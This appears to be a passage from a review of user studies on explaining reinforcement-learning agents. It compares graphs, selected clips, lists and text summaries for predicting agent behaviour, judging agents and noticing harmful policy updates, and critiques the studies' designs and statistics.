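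Without a graph, people chose the right action 3 percent of the time, far below the 33 percent that guessing among three actions would give. They clearly had a firm but wrong idea of what the car would do, probably that it would accelerate towards the goal. In such a task, a graph can help simply by making people doubt their intuition. With Topin and Veloso's graph, people chose the right action 28 percent of the time even after learning the right node, so they may have been guessing. McCalmon and colleagues picked Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive. A graph would probably help less when people's first guess is right.

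Only the CAPS graph had labels in words, though Zahavy and colleagues' graph illustrated its groups with pictures, which also helped people. A person can match a label like "high up on the left slope" to a picture without understanding anything about the policy. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the CAPS groups and how much from the labels. Adding the same kind of labels to all three graphs would have separated the two effects.

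The question about the action was also mostly a test of reading the graph. People who knew the node could look up the action on its arrows, and 32 of the 36 who had found the right CAPS node did so correctly. A harder test would take the graph away and ask about new situations, to see what people remember and whether they can apply it.

Liu and colleagues ran a second study with students, who answered questions about CAPS graphs for a grid world (51 responses) and for Mountain Car (44 responses). Nearly all of them named the right action. The graphs show the number of steps to the goal, but only 61 percent gave the right number for the grid world, and 80 percent did for Mountain Car. The researchers suspect that people counted squares in the picture of the grid instead of reading the graph. People may ignore an explanation when they think they can work out the answer themselves.

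Questions about a team of agents are harder to answer from such graphs. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from November 2025, tested two kinds of summary on 20 participants, each of whom used both. One kind showed a CAPS-style graph for each agent, side by side, with that agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The other showed which agents do each task, which tasks have to come first, and the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, with how often each occurred.

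Participants answered six questions with each kind of summary, such as whether a certain robot can complete a task or whether one task always comes before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the lists and 3.1 with the graphs (p ≤ 0.01). Readers can find the answers almost directly in the lists, but they have to combine several graphs to work them out, and the individual agents' most likely sequences may not occur together. The result is good evidence that a summary of a team should describe what its members do jointly. It is weaker evidence that lists are better than graphs in general, because the two summaries contained different information.

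In a second study in the same paper, 21 participants read short written answers to questions such as when the agents do a task or why they don't. One version of the answers separated the conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold. The other gave only definite conditions, worked out for each agent separately. People predicted the agents' behaviour much better with the first version, for all three types of question, and the extra detail didn't slow them down. This supports stating uncertainty openly in written explanations.

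People also differ in how they make predictions from examples. Lage and colleagues found in 2019 that people sometimes imitate the examples and sometimes infer the agent's goal, depending on the context. No one way of selecting examples is therefore likely to be best for every task.

### Judging whether an agent is good

In 2018, Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people to judge agents from short summaries. People judged the agents' abilities more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from clips chosen in simpler ways. The study compared ways of selecting clips, so it doesn't show whether clips are better than other kinds of explanation.

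Huang and colleagues designed critical states to help people decide whether to use a policy and when to take over from it, and found that people who saw them made better-informed decisions about both. McCalmon and colleagues cite this work for the claim that highlighting critical states improves people's trust in an agent. However, critical states can also reveal a policy's faults, in which case more trust would not be an improvement.

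In 2022, Amitai and Amir studied how people choose between two agents. People identified the better agent more often with DISAGREEMENTS, which shows what both agents do after they disagree, than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. DISAGREEMENTS was also no worse at showing how the agents' behaviour differs. Part of the benefit may come from the layout, because DISAGREEMENTS shows both agents on screen at once. Showing HIGHLIGHTS moments the same way, with both agents starting from the same state, would help separate the effect of the layout from the effect of which moments are chosen.

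A person may also have to choose between an old and a new version of the same agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this choice in a grid world where an agent collects coloured balls and should avoid lava. The study, from October 2025, went through the following steps five times:

1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. The participant corrected any actions they disagreed with.
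3. The system picked the policy that best matched all the corrections so far from a small set of trained policies.
4. The participant saw the old and the new policy play side by side, and chose which one to keep.

The researchers told all participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. They kept data from 280 participants in four groups. One group saw the two policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison, and the system adopted every update automatically.

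People learned about the situation they saw. Those who watched the policies on the corrected board were best at judging which policy was better on that board. When the update had helped there, they were right 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for people who saw the board with the largest difference. But when an update had lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards, people who saw the corrected board noticed only 42.0 percent of the time, compared with 72.7 percent for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

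The 42.0 percent is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Seeing an improvement on one board evidently convinced many people that the agent had improved everywhere. Accepting every update would have been a decent strategy overall, because about 65 percent of the updates in the control group raised the average score. But it fails for the harmful updates, which users most need to notice.

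At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play it. In the group that saw the largest differences, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves. No other group showed this pattern. This result is more useful than a rise in trust because it shows that people relied on the agent when doing so was justified.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers found the board with the largest difference by using the same scoring rule that determined the right answer. A system that has the user's scoring rule could calculate which policy is better and tell the user. A system without the rule would have to find informative boards another way, and the study doesn't show how well that would work. Second, the statistical tests of these choices seem to treat several choices by one person as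 if different people had made them, since the reported test values are too large for one value per person. This makes the results look more certain than they are, though a gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to disappear.

### Preference, confidence and accuracy

Most of these studies also asked people how much they liked the explanations. The table compares these ratings with what people got right.

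| Study | Accuracy | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Luss and colleagues | Higher with SSX than with Viper-D | SSX higher on all four questions |
| Reward bars | Higher with bars than with clips | No clear difference between bars and HIGHLIGHTS clips |
| Team summaries | Higher with lists than with graphs | Lists higher on one of seven questions |
| Solomon and colleagues | Harmful updates easier to notice on the board with the largest difference | No significant difference in satisfaction |
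| Admoni and colleagues | No significant difference between text and clips | Text higher on all eight questions |

Of the studies in the table, only the SSX study shows clear agreement between ratings and accuracy. The two also agree in the second study of agent teams, where people rated the answers that included uncertain conditions higher on all seven rating questions. The ratings of the team summaries are more surprising. People did better with the lists than with the graphs and learned this from their scores before giving ratings, but they rated the lists higher only for completeness (p ≤ 0.04). Even that difference may be due to chance, because with seven independent ratings and no real differences, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 30 percent. To explain the ratings, the researchers suggest that people were used to the flowchart style of the graphs.

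Admoni and colleagues found the strongest preference for text. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, rated the text and the clips, and then compared the two. Of the 192 participants, 75.5 percent preferred the text. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no preference and higher numbers favour the text, the average was 5.97.

Judging by their comments, participants may have preferred the text partly because it gave reasons for the agent's behavior, whether or not those reasons were right. One wrote that in parts of the video "the agent seems to turn random corners. The summary explains why." But the language model had to infer such reasons from the logs, and participants had only a short video to check them against.

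Text also made people more confident in one case, that of the short-sighted agent. Those who read about it were surer of their choice than those who watched clips (p = 0.0008), but they were not significantly more accurate. This extra confidence can do harm if it leads people to stop checking what the agent does.

Liu and colleagues measured students' confidence before and after they used a CAPS graph and asked "what if" questions about the agent. According to the abstract, confidence rose for 68.2 percent of users, but the tables show a rise in 21 of the 44 responses for Mountain Car (47.7 percent) and 15 of the 51 for the grid world (29.4 percent). Confidence fell in nearly a fifth of the responses for each task. The abstract's figure would match 30 of the 44 Mountain Car responses, so it may also include people who began at the top of the scale and stayed there. The study had no comparison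 group, so it can't rule out that some people became more confident just from spending time on the task.

Ratings can still be informative about the specific thing people are asked to rate. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, people who saw the corrected board a second time gave the highest ratings for how well the comparison showed the effect of their feedback. Those ratings were accurate, since the comparison showed that effect directly. But these people were much worse at noticing when an update had harmed the agent overall. A designer who relied on this rating would choose the display that leaves people more likely to accept a harmful update.

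### How far the results carry

The studies suggest that different explanations suit different questions. A graph with groups of states labelled in words helps people look up the agent's next action. Clips help most for comparing two agents, provided the clips show both in the same situation and the agents act differently there. Lists and short texts work well for questions about who does what and in what order. Critical states help people decide when to take over from the agent. People did best on questions about an agent's priorities when they saw numbers from its own value estimates.

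These advantages are all relative to the alternative in each study, and some of the alternatives were weak. CAPS was compared with methods that lacked its labels in words, and SSX with rules that many people found unclear. The graphs for teams left out how the agents work together. A new method can easily outperform a weak alternative, and the size of its lead is little evidence of how it would do against a good one.

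Tests with few answer choices also make people's understanding look better than it is. Suppose six in ten people notice one detail that reveals the answer, such as food disappearing from the board, and the rest guess. The group will get 80 percent of the answers right if there are two choices but only 68 percent if there are five, even though they know the same amount in both cases.

Most of the studies compared agents trained to behave very differently, or included one that acts at random. People choosing between two products would more often face agents that behave alike in most situations. The two close preferences in the reward-bar study are probably a better guide to such choices. With the best explanation, people answered correctly 55 percent of the time for one and 31 percent for the other. All the accuracy tests also use games, grid worlds or simulated driving, so they don't show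 whether people can predict what a language-model agent will do from a summary of its runs.

The researcher Ofra Amir co-authored every study of clips described here, from the first test of HIGHLIGHTS to the comparison with text. One advantage of this is that the studies use similar methods and questionnaires, but it also means that tests by other groups would add a lot.

### Strategic states against clips

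None of these studies compares strategic states directly with selected clips. Luss and colleagues left clips out of their study because methods such as HIGHLIGHTS need estimates of action values, and because important states are not necessarily states that one should aim for. The first reason is not very convincing, because they estimated such values for Minipacman in a separate experiment. It would take a study to find out whether the second matters, because a viewer of HIGHLIGHTS also sees the moves before and after the important state and might learn the agent's aim from those.

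The closest evidence comes from *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where some people saw clips and others saw only the middle image of each clip. People did better with the still images, but only the still images came with reward bars. No group saw the images without bars, so the study doesn't show what people lose when they can't see the agent move. The images were also selected by importance or at random, so none were strategic states in the sense of SSX.

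A direct test could use the EAT and HUNT policies again. One group would see strategic states and another would see HIGHLIGHTS clips for the same amount of time. A third group would see random boards and a fourth would see random clips, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the selection. Everyone would then answer the same questions about new boards: which policy is playing, what Pacman will do next, and where it will be six moves later.

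Strategic states should help most with the last question, since they are meant to show where the agent is heading. Clips may help more with the next move because they show individual actions in context. If clips helped just as much with the last question, there would be little reason to compute strategic states for games that people can watch.

If each person answered one question, such a test would need about 290 people per group to reliably detect a difference between 70 and 80 percent accuracy. That is roughly nine times the 32 people whose answers Luss and colleagues analysed in the SSX study. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number of people needed.
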